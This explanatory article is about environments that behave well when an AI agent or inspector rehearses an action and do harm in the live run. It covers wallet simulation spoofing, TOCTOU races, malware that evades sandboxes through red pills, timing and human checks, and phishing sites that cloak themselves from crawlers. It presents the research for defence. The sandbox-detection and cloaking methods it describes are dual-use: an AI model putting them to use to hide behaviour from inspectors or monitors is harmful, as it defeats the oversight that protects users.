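# Adversarial environments that behave differently when an agent is only rehearsing

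## Rehearsals, and three ways they can mislead

Computer systems often try an action out before doing it for real, and some hostile programs, websites and blockchain contracts behave well in the trial and do harm afterwards. *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, an article by the anti-fraud company Scam Sniffer, describes a theft in which a user's cryptocurrency wallet previewed a transaction and showed a tiny gain in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The user signed, and the real transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, about $460,895.

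The same thing can happen to an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the American standards institute ANSI, describes agents as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act towards a goal without constant human intervention. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a web browser, describes a loop in which the agent observes the page, decides on a step, applies it to the live page and observes again. The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on, such as a web page and the server behind it, a folder of files or a blockchain.

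A rehearsal is any trial of an action before the live run, when the agent carries it out for real and its effects count. Rehearsals come in several forms. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which a suspect program can run without doing damage. Under one definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, the program gets only essential permissions and usually cannot reach the file system or the network. A dry run is a mode in which a program reports what it would do without changing anything, as when a copying tool lists the files it would overwrite.

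The wallet preview belongs to a third form, transaction simulation. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger that runs when a transaction calls it. Transaction simulation runs a proposed transaction on a copy of the ledger's current state to preview its effects. The wallet maker MetaMask's help page *What are transaction simulations?* calls it "a test run of your transaction", and the user sees an estimated change in the account's balance.

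A pre-execution check, the decision to allow or refuse an action before the live run, often follows a rehearsal. If the check relies on the rehearsal, it rests on an inference that the live run will go the same way. MetaMask acknowledges that ordinary simulations assume a contract behaves the same in the preview and on the chain, which is not always true.

### State and context

A small model helps show where the inference fails. It treats the outcome of an action as *f*(*a*, *s*, *c*), where *a* is the action, such as pressing a button or signing a transaction. The state *s* is everything in the environment that could affect the result, such as the price in a shop's database, the file that a name points to, or the values stored in a smart contract. The context *c* is the circumstances of the run, meaning who is asking, on what machine, and for how long.

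A rehearsal shows *f*(*a*, *s*₁, *c*₁), and the live run produces *f*(*a*, *s*₂, *c*₂). The two runs are never quite the same, if only because one comes later, but the rehearsal is a good guide as long as the differences don't affect the outcome. A rehearsal can mislead in three ways.

In recognition, the environment detects a sign that someone is rehearsing or inspecting it, and behaves well as a result. The state may be identical in the rehearsal and the real run, but the context differs. Sandboxes are vulnerable to this because the isolation that makes them safe also makes them unlike an ordinary computer. Malware that behaves harmlessly inside them is common enough that researchers have counted it. AI safety research also deals with models that behave better when they detect a test, but in recognition it is the environment that detects the test.

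State drift doesn't require the environment to detect the rehearsal. The environment changes between the check and the live run, so a correct check no longer applies. Most changes are harmless. A news site can rotate its banners without affecting a reader who wants the weather. Jiang and colleagues therefore define the vulnerability narrowly. They write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the concrete thing that action *a* refers to in state *s*, such as the button under a click or the price behind a "confirm" control. An agent is vulnerable when the state changes between check and use and Bind(*a*, *s*) changes with it, so that the same click does something else.

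Delayed harm starts only after the rehearsal has ended. It could be classed as a difference of context, since the length of a run is part of its context, but it deserves a separate name because the environment doesn't have to react to anything. A program that does damage on the thirtieth day will pass a one-hour trial even if its author never thought about trials.

### One purchase, previewed and then paid for

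Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for at most $40. The agent, or a checking service that works for it, opens the shop's page, puts the kettle in the basket and stops at the last screen before payment. The total is $35 and the seller is the one the user wanted, so the purchase passes the check and the agent buys the kettle.

With recognition, the shop has two pages from the start. Its server classifies the first visit as an inspection and returns the honest page, then returns a different page, with a total of $55, when the agent visits to buy. A real buyer could never have paid the price on the honest page, even at the moment the checking service read it.

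With state drift, the shop shows everybody the same page, but the page can change after the agent reads it. At ten o'clock the kettle costs $35. A minute later it costs $55, but the button has not moved, and the agent presses it based on the old price. Jiang and colleagues describe this case, in which the price refreshes while the control that confirms the purchase stays the same. The agent overspends whether the seller timed the change to catch agents or a sale ended.

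With delayed harm, the page is the same for everyone, the price doesn't change, and the card statement shows $35. But the order also opens a subscription, and a month later the shop charges another $35. The preview showed the first payment correctly but ended before the second.

A second check could have revealed the double page or the price rise, depending on how it was made, but not the subscription. Loading the page from an ordinary customer's computer at the same moment as the inspection would have exposed the double page, but not the price rise, because the price had not yet changed. Checking again just before payment would have caught the new price, but if the same checking service had made that check, it would have received the honest page again and missed the double page.

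### Why the remedies differ

The wallet theft shows why it matters to tell the cases apart. Scam Sniffer reports that the phishing site changed the contract's state after the preview and that the victim signed about 30 seconds after the change. This is state drift, and a new simulation at the moment of signing should have shown the loss. Scam Sniffer advises wallets to refresh a simulation before any critical operation and to display how old it is.

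MetaMask describes an attack that would look the same to the victim, with a small gain in the preview and a drained account afterwards, but here the contract detects the simulation. Refreshing the preview doesn't help, because the new one shows the same false result, and a recent timestamp may even make the user more confident.

To counter recognition, a defender has to change the context of the rehearsal, either by making it resemble a live run so closely that the environment cannot tell them apart, or by rehearsing in several contexts and comparing the results. To counter state drift, the defender can shorten the time between rehearsal and action, hold the state still, or make the action refer to something that cannot change. Better imitation does not help with drift, because the rehearsal was already accurate. Delayed harm calls for longer observation, reading the program instead of only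 running it, or limits that stay in force after the action, such as a payment card that works only once. No trial is long enough to rule out delayed harm by itself, because the harm can begin after the trial ends.

A post-condition can guard against more than one of these problems. It sets a requirement on the result, and the live run cancels the action if the result does not meet it. In MetaMask's version, the real transaction reverts if its effects do not match the simulation, and the user loses only the network fee. Because the test works regardless of why the result differs, it can stop a contract that recognised the preview as well as one whose state changed afterwards. But it checks the result at the end of the transaction, so it cannot catch harm that begins a week later.

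### The file that changes behind its name

Computer security researchers have studied state drift for half a century under the name time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. In *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, a study prepared for the US National Bureau of Standards, Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976) noted that the name was already in occasional use and described a "timing window". An operating system verifies a value, leaves it in memory that a user's program can also reach, and later fetches it again. If the program changes the value in between, the system acts on a value it never verified.

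*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the classic example. On Unix operating systems, certain programs run with the administrator's full powers while doing a job for an ordinary user. Suppose such a program has to save data in the user's file. Because it could write to any file on the machine, it first checks whether the user may write to the file with this name. The check passes. Before the program opens the file, the user deletes it and makes its name an alias for the system's password file. The program then opens that name and writes to the password file, which the user had no right to change.

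This race differs from recognition because the check's result was true when the program made the check. The flaw arises because Unix looks up a file's name afresh each time, so the same name can later lead to a different file. Programs can also use a file descriptor, a handle that the system issues when a program opens a file and that stays bound to that file. Bishop and Dilger show that the flaw does not arise if both steps use descriptors, because there is no longer a name to redirect.

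They also distinguish two conditions that an attacker needs. The program must leave an interval between the check and the action that depends on it, and during that interval the attacker must be able to change whatever the check established. A file in a directory that the attacker cannot modify is safe however slow the program is. An agent can usefully ask how long the gap is between any rehearsal and the real action, and who can change things during it.

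MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry on TOCTOU in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends shortening the interval between check and use when nothing better is possible, but warns that this "will not fix the problem" and only makes an attack harder. A lock works better if the program takes it before the check. MITRE's most basic advice is to skip the prior check, since it can give a false sense of security. That advice is too strong for agents, because rehearsals also catch an agent's own mistakes, but the warning about false security applies to agents well enough.

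*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) extends the concept from operating systems to AI agents. Here the gap falls between successive tool calls, the requests through which an agent operates other software. For example, an agent reads a calendar in one call and books a meeting in the next, assuming the calendar hasn't changed. Under the paper's definition, the change may come from an adversary or from the routine operation of another process.

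### Divergence without an attacker

That last possibility is an ordinary one. In *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, a talk based on two years of simulating users' transactions, Persson (2024) listed randomness, changes of state, and contracts that behave differently in simulation as reasons why a live transaction can differ from its preview. A contract that hands out one of several collectibles at random may show one in the preview and deliver another. In the model, chance is then another input to *f*, so even a rehearsal with the right state and context shows only one possible outcome.

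Web pages also change while visitors are using them. Jiang and colleagues show the *Forbes* homepage, where an advertisement loads late and partly covers the spot an agent has already chosen to click, so the click lands on the advertisement. A person would usually notice and wait.

Shoppers can see different prices for the same item at the same moment. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a test in which volunteers simultaneously filled baskets with the same goods from the same stores on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. The test found more than one price for 74% of the items. A dozen eggs at one Washington store had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The shoppers' age, income, race and gender did not explain the differences, and Instacart said that it had assigned the prices at random, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program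 that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). A difference in context can therefore make a rehearsal misleading without any attempt to deceive an inspector. An agent that previewed a basket from one account and bought it from another could have paid more than it expected, even though the platform had not recognised the preview as a rehearsal.

Stale checks can do far more damage than that, even without an adversary. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business in October 2025. Several copies of one program were updating the records that tell other computers where to find a large database service. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the one in force. While unusual delays held up one copy, another applied a much newer plan. The slow copy, relying on its old check, then overwrote the new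 plan with its own. A clean-up routine deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the service in the affected region. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

Caches, which keep copies of earlier answers to save time, prolonged the problem slightly. AWS had restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but customers could reconnect only as their cached copies expired over the next fifteen minutes. Meanwhile, two computers could look up the same address and get different results.

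A mismatch between rehearsal and live run is therefore weak evidence of an attack when prices, pages or records routinely change. A check that refused every mismatch would block many legitimate purchases. The agent buying the kettle does better to decide beforehand which differences matter. It can accept a price change from $35 to $36, but it has to stop if the price rises to $55, the seller's name changes, or a second payment appears that nobody ordered.

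## Malware that behaves well in analysis sandboxes

Antivirus companies have long experience of recognition, because they run suspect files in sandboxes to see what they do. Malware appears too quickly for people to examine it all by hand. Mandl, Nentwich and colleagues noted in *ANUBIS*, a conference talk about the sandbox of that name, that an in-depth analysis by human experts can take several days. Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues reported in *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* that by 2010 Anubis was receiving several thousand samples a day, more than its two physical machines could handle.

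Malware authors compress and scramble their code to make it hard to read. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, 2018) describes how this pushed analysts towards running the file and judging it by its behaviour. This rehearsal takes place in a sandbox, which typically lets the file run for a few minutes, records what it changes and which computers it contacts, and then returns the machine to a clean state. Analysts first used sandbox reports to understand malware, but sandboxes have since become central to detecting it as well, so a file that looks harmless during the run can get through.

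As Balzarotti and colleagues point out, malware that escapes automated screening can operate, and earn money, for longer. This gives malware authors a reason to make their programs behave well under observation. Many programs look for evidence of a sandbox before they do anything incriminating, and if they find it, they stop or do something harmless. Researchers call this a split personality.

### Red pills and other ways to evade a sandbox

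Most sandboxes use a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, because it isolates the suspect program and is quick to reset. In 2004 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska published a way for a program to detect that it is running in a virtual machine using "(almost) one CPU instruction". She called it Red Pill, after the pill that reveals to the hero of the 1999 film *The Matrix* that he has been living in a simulation.

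Joanna Rutkowska's Red Pill check read the memory address of the interrupt descriptor table, a system table whose address is different inside a virtual machine. The University of Calgary's *Virtual Machine Fingerprinting* compares this to waking up to find that your home address is two blocks away. "Red pill" soon became a general name for such checks, and people later used it for smart contracts that detect a simulated transaction.

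The main tactic that Afianian and colleagues found was fingerprinting, which means looking for signs of an artificial machine, as a red pill does. Other malware looks for signs of a human user, because a sandbox usually processes files with nobody at the keyboard. Afianian and colleagues call this a reverse Turing test, because a program tests whether it is dealing with a person.

Malware can also wait until the sandbox's few minutes of analysis are over, so it doesn't need to recognize the sandbox. Afianian and colleagues observed malware authors turning to such tactics because sandbox makers had concentrated on making their machines harder to detect.

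### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of how much malware evades analysis range from 0.03% to more than 80%. In *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier figures from Chen, Bayer, Lindorfer, Branco and Polino, each with colleagues, and from the security company Symantec. They then made their own count.

| Study | What it counted | Share of samples |
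|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2008), 6,900 samples | Less malicious behaviour under instrumentation | 40% (debugger 39%, virtual machine 4%) |
| Bayer and colleagues (2009), 901,294 samples | Techniques aimed specifically at Anubis | 0.03% |
| Lindorfer and colleagues (2011) | Attempts to evade Anubis | 25.56% |
| Branco and colleagues (2012) | Techniques against virtual machines | 81.40% |
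| Symantec, samples from 2012 to early 2014 | Techniques against one make of virtual machine | 20% |
| Polino and colleagues (2017), 7,006 samples | Techniques against one type of monitoring tool | 15.6% |
| Maffia and colleagues, 18,306 samples from 2020 | Any of 49 known techniques | 40.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Chen and colleagues compared each program's behaviour with and without instrumentation. Their 40% figure mostly reflects reactions to a debugger, a tool that lets an analyst step through a program one instruction at a time. Automated sandboxes rely more on virtual machines, so the 4% figure for virtual machines is more relevant to rehearsals.

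Bayer and colleagues looked for techniques against one particular sandbox, Anubis, and their figure of 0.03% is a lower bound. Another 12.45% of their samples stopped after little activity. Some of those programs may have recognised Anubis, but a program also stops early if it lacks a component or cannot reach the server that controls it. The true share in that collection could therefore be anywhere from 0.03% to several hundred times that.

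Two years later, Lindorfer and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of their samples tried to evade the same sandbox. They inferred evasion from differences in behaviour between environments and used a different collection of malware, so the two figures do not show a trend. Even studies from about the same time, such as Branco's and Symantec's, have widely different results. Maffia and colleagues attribute much of this variation to small collections and unclear methods.

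### Five years of samples, measured the same way

Maffia and colleagues applied one method to 183,340 Windows programs to get comparable figures. These included 100,000 malware samples spread equally over 2016 to 2020, a recent collection covering 697 malware families, 3,769 samples from targeted attacks, and 9,871 legitimate programs. Their tool monitors a running program for 53 published techniques and gives false answers to checks that would otherwise expose the tool. Without those false answers, a program might stop at its first successful check and never run the others.

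The share of malware using at least one evasion technique was 32.0% in 2016, 29.8% in 2018 and 40.4% in 2020. These figures exclude four of the 53 techniques because legitimate programs use them too often. When the researchers turned off the false answers for those four, or supplied suspicious ones, programs behaved the same about 92% of the time. An earlier study that counted the four as evasion would have badly overestimated how common evasion was.

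The 40.4% figure includes samples whose evasive techniques fail, so it is not the share of malware that gets past a sandbox. About 80% of the recent evasive samples use techniques against debuggers, while only about 20% check for a virtual machine. This suggests that about 8% of all recent samples check for a virtual machine (20% of 40.4%), although timing and other checks can also expose a sandbox. The most common technique over the five years removes part of the program's description from memory to hinder later examination, but this does not make the program behave any better during the run.

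The tool would also miss new techniques, because it detects only published ones. Malware for targeted attacks raises a different problem, because it often inspects a machine to check whether it has reached the intended victim. Such a program could stay inactive in a sandbox for the same reason it does on almost every other computer, even if its author never considered sandboxes.

A result for one sample is weak evidence about other samples in the same malware family. About two-thirds of the families contained at least one evasive sample, but only 33 consisted entirely of evasive samples. Even if a defender rehearses one version of a program successfully, the next version may evade the same sandbox.

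Evasion is also a poor basis for classifying a program as malware. Maffia and colleagues found it in 8.4% of the legitimate programs that ran, probably an underestimate because their collection had few commercial products such as video games, which often resist inspection to prevent piracy. *An In-kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks* (2025) cites another study that found these techniques less often in legitimate software than in malware, but most computers have far more legitimate programs than malicious ones. If one program in a hundred were malicious, and 40.4% of malicious programs and 8.4% of legitimate ones used evasive techniques, fewer than one in twenty programs using them would be malware.

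Estimates of the share of malware that evades sandboxes still differ. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 40% to 80%. Measurements from 2026 instead cover how well sandboxes pass for ordinary computers.

### More realistic sandboxes

Malware can recognise a sandbox by its differences from an ordinary computer, so defenders try to remove those differences. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, describe three rounds of this contest. Defenders first hid the traces that virtualisation software leaves on a machine. Malware authors then turned to timing and to flaws in hardware emulation, and defenders responded with better emulation and with real machines. Next, malware authors began to test whether a computer looked used. A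 freshly reset sandbox has little history, so defenders gave theirs an artificial one.

Sui and colleagues looked for signs that still distinguish sandboxes from real computers. They ran probes on seven commercial and open-source sandboxes and on three reference computers with AI software. Traditional checks for a virtual machine no longer reliably distinguished the sandboxes from the reference computers. But of 450 traces that AI software can leave behind, twelve appeared on the reference computers and in none of the sandboxes. To confirm the cause, the researchers installed AI software on a clean machine in 214 steps, and the detection rate rose from 0.6% to 17.8%. Closer inspection exposed superficial copies of the traces, and maintaining the real software in every sandbox would be expensive.

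This study measures what malware could recognise but doesn't count how many samples do. The gap it found also depends on the choice of reference computers. Many people have no AI software of this kind, so malware that treated its absence as a sign of a sandbox would not attack their computers either.

A defender can also leave the sandbox imperfect and neutralise the malware's checks, as Maffia and colleagues did with their false answers. Writing such countermeasures by hand takes time, so *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) explores having a language model write the rules that get a sandbox past a program's checks. The results depended on the malware family. The system did better than the best existing sandbox on Jalapeno, for example, but worse on SmokeLoader.

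### The case against an undetectable virtual machine

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that better imitation will not eventually produce a virtual machine that no program can detect. Some of them worked for companies that make virtual machines, and their argument starts from what those products are for.

Customers want virtual machines to run ordinary software correctly and fast, so makers have little reason to reproduce hardware details that almost no software depends on. As a result, some virtual machines present combinations of parts that no real computer has. Makers could copy real devices more closely, but hardware changes constantly, and each new imitation could introduce its own detectable errors.

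Timing differences are even harder to hide. Some operations take longer in a virtual machine, others take less time, and the variation between attempts also differs. Software can hide a delay by slowing the clock that the program sees, but the program can compare the timing of different operations, so the false clock has to account for all of them consistently. Doing this perfectly would mean simulating the whole computer cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown at about 25,000 times, so one minute of activity would take more than 17 days.

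A virtual machine's imitation of a real computer would fail once it had a network connection, because malware can use any message from outside as a clock. The more time the virtual machine spends on its imitation, the further it falls behind the outside world. Disconnecting it would remove the outside clock, but much malware does its work over the network, so the rehearsal would miss some of the behaviour it was meant to show.

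The argument assumes a determined adversary and a virtual machine whose only defense is its resemblance to a real one. It does not show that any particular piece of malware will detect a difference between the two, and it does not cover defenders who disable a program's checks. Garfinkel and colleagues exclude these methods because they require knowing the check in advance and so cannot stop a new one.

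Garfinkel and colleagues were nevertheless not very worried about malware that avoided virtual machines. Businesses were moving their own work onto these machines, so such malware would soon lose a large share of its commercial, military and institutional targets. They added that if malware did switch itself off in virtual machines, that would be another reason to use them.

Later data fit this prediction. Maffia and colleagues found that checks for virtual machines became less common between 2016 and 2020. One such check was the most common technique in 2016 and 2017 but had dropped out of the top twenty by 2020. They suggest the same explanation, that infecting virtual machines had become worthwhile, but their data cannot establish the motive.

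Malware that behaves well in sandboxes loses victims only if their computers share the feature it uses to detect a sandbox. Many valuable computers are virtual, so malware that avoids all virtual machines misses them. But hardly any run as slowly as a full simulation, so malware that checks for slowness loses few victims. A defender therefore gains more from making a sandbox resemble the machines that attackers want to infect than from trying to make the imitation perfect.

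An AI agent should rehearse a program on a machine that resembles the one it will use for the live run. If it rehearses in a virtual machine and then runs the program on its user's laptop, the program could detect the difference. If both runs use the same kind of virtual machine, with similar software and network access, malware that avoids attacking virtual machines will be as harmless in the live run as it was in the rehearsal.

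### Real hardware

Defenders can avoid using a virtual machine by running the suspect program on a physical computer, but they must then clean that computer after each sample. *BareBox* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2011) describes a system that could restore a running copy of Windows within four seconds, without a reboot. All 42 samples tested, from seven malware families known to stay silent in virtual or emulated environments, showed their malicious behaviour.

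BareBox kept a clean copy of the system in the computer's own memory, where malware could still find it. Three years later, the same team's *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) used physical computers with no monitoring software running alongside the malware. It compared the contents of the disk after each run with its clean state and recorded network traffic from outside the machine.

An ordinary sandbox can record each request that a program makes to the operating system, but BareCloud, which runs malware on real hardware, records only network traffic and lasting changes to the disk. Kirat and colleagues argue that malware can do little serious harm without producing one or the other. Malware can still evade BareCloud by delaying its activity or checking for a human user, and it can identify the system by its hardware components. Kirat and colleagues kept the system private because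 attackers who can submit programs to a sandbox can use them to study it.

### Longer runs

The direct way to counter malware that waits before acting is to run each file for longer, but this reduces the number of files a sandbox can analyze. The Anubis sandbox had ten virtual workers and stopped each run after at most four minutes. It could complete 3,600 four-minute runs a day, but only 240 hour-long runs. Several thousand new samples arrived daily, so its operators could not run each one for an hour.

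A sandbox can instead shorten the wait. The tool that Maffia and colleagues built shortens the pauses a program requests and moves forward the clock the program reads, so that the full time appears to have passed. This works for straightforward pauses, but a program can also stall by running computations, which a sandbox cannot simply skip. Kirat and colleagues describe the inability to handle stalling in general as a limitation of all analysis that runs the program.

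Evidence suggests that short runs are usually enough. Kuechler and colleagues found that the amount of code a malware sample executes levels off after about two minutes. Citing this result, Maffia and colleagues ran each program for five minutes, which equals about two minutes and twenty seconds of normal activity because their tool slows programs down. The finding supports short runs for learning something about most samples, but it gives much less assurance about a single program, which may still be waiting when the run ends.

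### Running a program twice and comparing

Defenders can use malware's evasion to detect it by comparing how a program behaves on different machines. If it does damage on one and nothing on another, the difference is a sign that something is wrong, even if the defender doesn't know how the program told the machines apart. However, programs also behave differently between runs for harmless reasons.

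Balzarotti and colleagues ran ten malware samples known to contain no checks for a virtual machine in two environments with the same version of Windows. Five behaved differently between the two, so a defender who treated every difference as evasion would have been wrong about half the samples.

Their solution was to hold the program's inputs constant. The system first runs the program on a reference machine and records each request it makes to the operating system, along with the answer. It then runs the program in the sandbox and replays the recorded answers. If the program now makes different requests, it has probably detected the sandbox. With this method, the five harmless differences disappeared, and all ten samples behaved the same in both environments.

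The method also caught real evasion. The researchers added six known checks, one at a time, to a malicious program whose source code they had. The original made 1,905 requests to the operating system, while each modified version stopped after 460 in the virtual machine it recognised. The system flagged all six, as well as ten samples from the wild that they had chosen for their protective packaging. Recording and replaying added only about 1% to the running time on average, so the method was practical as a filter to select samples for slower, more thorough analysis.

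The tests were small, and the prototype could not replay programs with several processes. Both environments were virtual or emulated, so malware that recognised both would behave harmlessly in each, and the comparison would show no difference.

BareCloud used physical computers as the reference for detecting malware that behaves differently in sandboxes. Kirat and colleagues ran each sample at the same time on real hardware and in three sandboxes built on different technologies (Anubis, Ether and Cuckoo Sandbox). They gave all four environments the same basic software and simulated local network, and returned the same answers to certain network requests. Running each sample simultaneously also reduced the risk that a control server would change its response between runs. Such state drift could make a sample behave differently even if it had not recognized a sandbox.

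The system scores how far a sample's behaviour in each sandbox differs from its behaviour on real hardware. The distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they have nothing in common. It compares general types of activity first and then the details, so a randomly chosen file name does not make two otherwise similar runs look unrelated. The overall deviation score is

*D* = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃²) / 3],

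where *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the distances for the three sandboxes. If *D* exceeds a chosen threshold, the system treats the sample as evasive.

To choose the threshold, the researchers used 111 samples they had manually confirmed as evasive and 119 that were not. At 0.84, the system raised no false alarms but found only 40.2% of the evasive samples. At 0.70, it found more than half, and over 98% of its alarms were correct. The higher threshold misses so many partly because a sample that behaved completely differently in two sandboxes but normally in the third would score only √(2/3), or about 0.82.

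Kirat and colleagues then applied the strict threshold to 110,005 samples collected over four months from July 2013, and the system flagged 5,835 of them, or 5.3%. That figure does not estimate how common evasion was, because the researchers had selected samples partly by their activity in Anubis and had set a threshold that would miss many cases. If the threshold missed the same share as in the first test, the true number would have been about 14,500, or 13%, but they had no independent way to check.

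Of the flagged samples, 2,530 made no lasting change in any of the three sandboxes but were active on real hardware. A defender with only the sandboxes would have seen three runs that all looked harmless. Even Ether, which was designed to be undetectable, showed no lasting activity for 78% of the flagged samples. Running several checks adds little if they all share the same weakness, and the useful comparison here was with real hardware, which did not share it.

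### Detectors that learned from sandboxes

Sandbox evasion can also distort the training of malware detectors. Many detectors use machine learning. Their developers run large numbers of known malicious and harmless programs in a sandbox, record a trace of what each program does, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. But once installed on a customer's computer, the detector analyzes traces recorded there instead of in a sandbox.

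Kaya and colleagues tested three such detectors. On sandbox traces, the detectors caught about 95% of malware when set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless programs. They then used about a million traces of 26,000 programs that an antivirus vendor had recorded on real computers. On these traces, detectors trained on sandbox traces caught only about 17% of the malware. Training on traces from real computers raised the figure to about 49%.

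Evasion accounts for only part of the drop. An antivirus product normally applies simpler tests first and leaves only the difficult programs for the behavioural detector, and the malicious programs in this collection had all got past the vendor's defences at the time. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of samples to allow for those earlier tests, the detection rate fell from 95% to about 60%, so comparing 95% with 17% exaggerates the effect of moving from sandboxes to ordinary computers.

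Part of the remaining problem is that sandbox runs are too similar. Related malware samples produce very similar traces in sandboxes, but the same sample can behave quite differently on different real computers. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023), a talk based on data from 5.6 million computers, also reported samples that changed their behaviour between machines and over time. Training a detector on traces from one or two sandboxes exposes it to little of this variation.

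Kaya and colleagues also found that detectors learn a misleading pattern from evasive malware. Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops almost at once and leaves a very short trace, so the detector learns that short traces indicate malware. This improves its results in sandbox tests, but on a victim's computer the same malware keeps running and doesn't leave the short trace.

Kaya and colleagues improved detection only slightly by training the models to give consistent answers for different traces of the same program and making other changes. Detection rose from 17% to 22% for models trained on sandbox traces, and from 49% to 52% for those trained on traces from real computers. Developers who train an AI agent's pre-execution check on rehearsals face the same risk, and would need to test the check on records of live runs before relying on its accuracy.

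## Websites that show inspectors a harmless page

A website can treat an inspector differently more easily than malware can, because the code that decides what to show can stay on the site's server. A browser opens a page by sending a request to the server, which answers each request separately. The request comes from a network address and usually includes a user agent, a line of text that names the visiting program, such as Chrome or Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine. The server can use the address or the user agent to choose which page to send, and the visitor sees only that page.

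Many sites serve different content to different kinds of visitor for good reasons, such as sending phones a narrower layout. When a site does this to mislead one kind of visitor, researchers call it cloaking, which is a form of recognition.

### From search rankings to phishing

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term "cloaking" to at least 1999. Search engines rank pages using copies fetched by automated programs called crawlers. The text that ranks best often differs from the text that sells, so companies that promised better rankings began to serve one page to crawlers and another to people. Scammers adopted the method. In May 2011, a Google search for a celebrity's Twitter account returned a result whose preview matched the search, but clicking it on a Windows computer led to a page selling fake antivirus software. When Wang and colleagues visited the same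 link while identifying themselves as a crawler, they got the site's harmless home page.

By 2016 criminals could buy ready-made software for showing inspectors a harmless page. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, in *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), obtained the ten packages discussed most on underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188. One of the lists they examined covered more than 50 million network addresses, including those of security companies, universities and hosting firms. Another, which cost $350 a year and was updated twice a day, covered search engine crawlers.

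They then built a detector that fetched each page with eleven browser profiles, from a simple robot to a phone on a mobile network, and compared the copies. On 94,946 labelled addresses, it wrongly flagged 0.9% of the ordinary ones and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. In a set of 135,577 search results and advertisements, it found cloaking against Googlebot in 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements. If it wrongly flagged ordinary advertisements at the same 0.9% rate, nearly a fifth of the flagged advertisements were not cloaked.

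These figures come from subjects that scammers favour, such as luxury goods and weight loss, and the rate of cloaking varies greatly by subject. Invernizzi and colleagues cite earlier work that found cloaking in 2.2% of Google searches for trending topics but in 61% of the results for narrow phrases about buying a particular drug.

Phishing sites imitate a bank or another trusted company to collect passwords and card numbers, and browsers warn users about the ones on a blocklist. When somebody reports a new address, the blocklist's operator typically sends a crawler to check it. The crawler is rehearsing a customer's visit, and a cloaked site passes the check by showing it a harmless page.

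Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) measured how much this cloaking helps phishers in *PhishFarm*. They built harmless PayPal-branded phishing sites, with PayPal's permission, so that they could vary the cloaking and hold everything else constant. In the main experiment, in mid-2018, they put 1,980 sites on new domains and reported them to five organisations that supply the blocklists. A sixth of the sites showed everyone the phishing page, while each of the others used one of five filters modelled on real phishing kits, the packages criminals use to build such sites.

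Browsers blocked 49.4% of the open sites but only 23.0% of the cloaked ones, according to *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by Doupé, one of the researchers. Among sites that were blocklisted, cloaking raised the average delay from 126 minutes to 238. About half of the open sites also went unblocked, although crawlers had successfully visited 97.4% of all open sites. An agent that checks a blocklist before opening a page should treat a missing entry as weak evidence of safety, especially if the site is only a few hours old.

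### Checks inside the page

A server has to classify a visitor mostly from the request, but a page can also use JavaScript to run checks in the visitor's browser. Such a page looks harmless at first and shows the phishing form only if the visitor passes, for example by responding as a person would but a simple crawler would not.

Client-side cloaking has a weakness that server-side cloaking lacks, because it sends the hidden page's code to every visitor, including the inspector. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that exploits this by running every branch of a page's script, regardless of the script's checks, and taking a screenshot of each result. If one branch shows a blank page and another a bank's login form, the page is cloaking. The tool took about 30 seconds per site, and its false positive and false negative rates were both below 2%.

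A study of 112,005 known phishing sites, collected over 14 months in 2018 and 2019, found that 31.3% had checks inside the page to hide the phishing content from inspectors. The share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. A fifth of the distinct implementations accounted for about three quarters of the cloaked sites, which suggests that a few phishing-kit authors supplied most of the cloaking code.

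Zhang and colleagues tested whether the checks worked by putting up 150 harmless sites with three kinds of check, reporting them to six organisations and monitoring three browsers for a week. Chrome and Opera blocked none of the sites. Microsoft Edge blocked 21 without getting past their checks, and only because its scanner flagged the way their code was written.

A check that stops scanners can also stop victims. The researchers paid 1,000 people to visit pages where the same checks hid the words "Hello World", and 879 gave usable answers. Everyone saw the words behind one check and 97.7% saw them behind another, but only 42.6% saw them behind the third. Malware that avoids virtual machines also loses some victims, and in both cases this loss limits how strict an attacker can make the checks.

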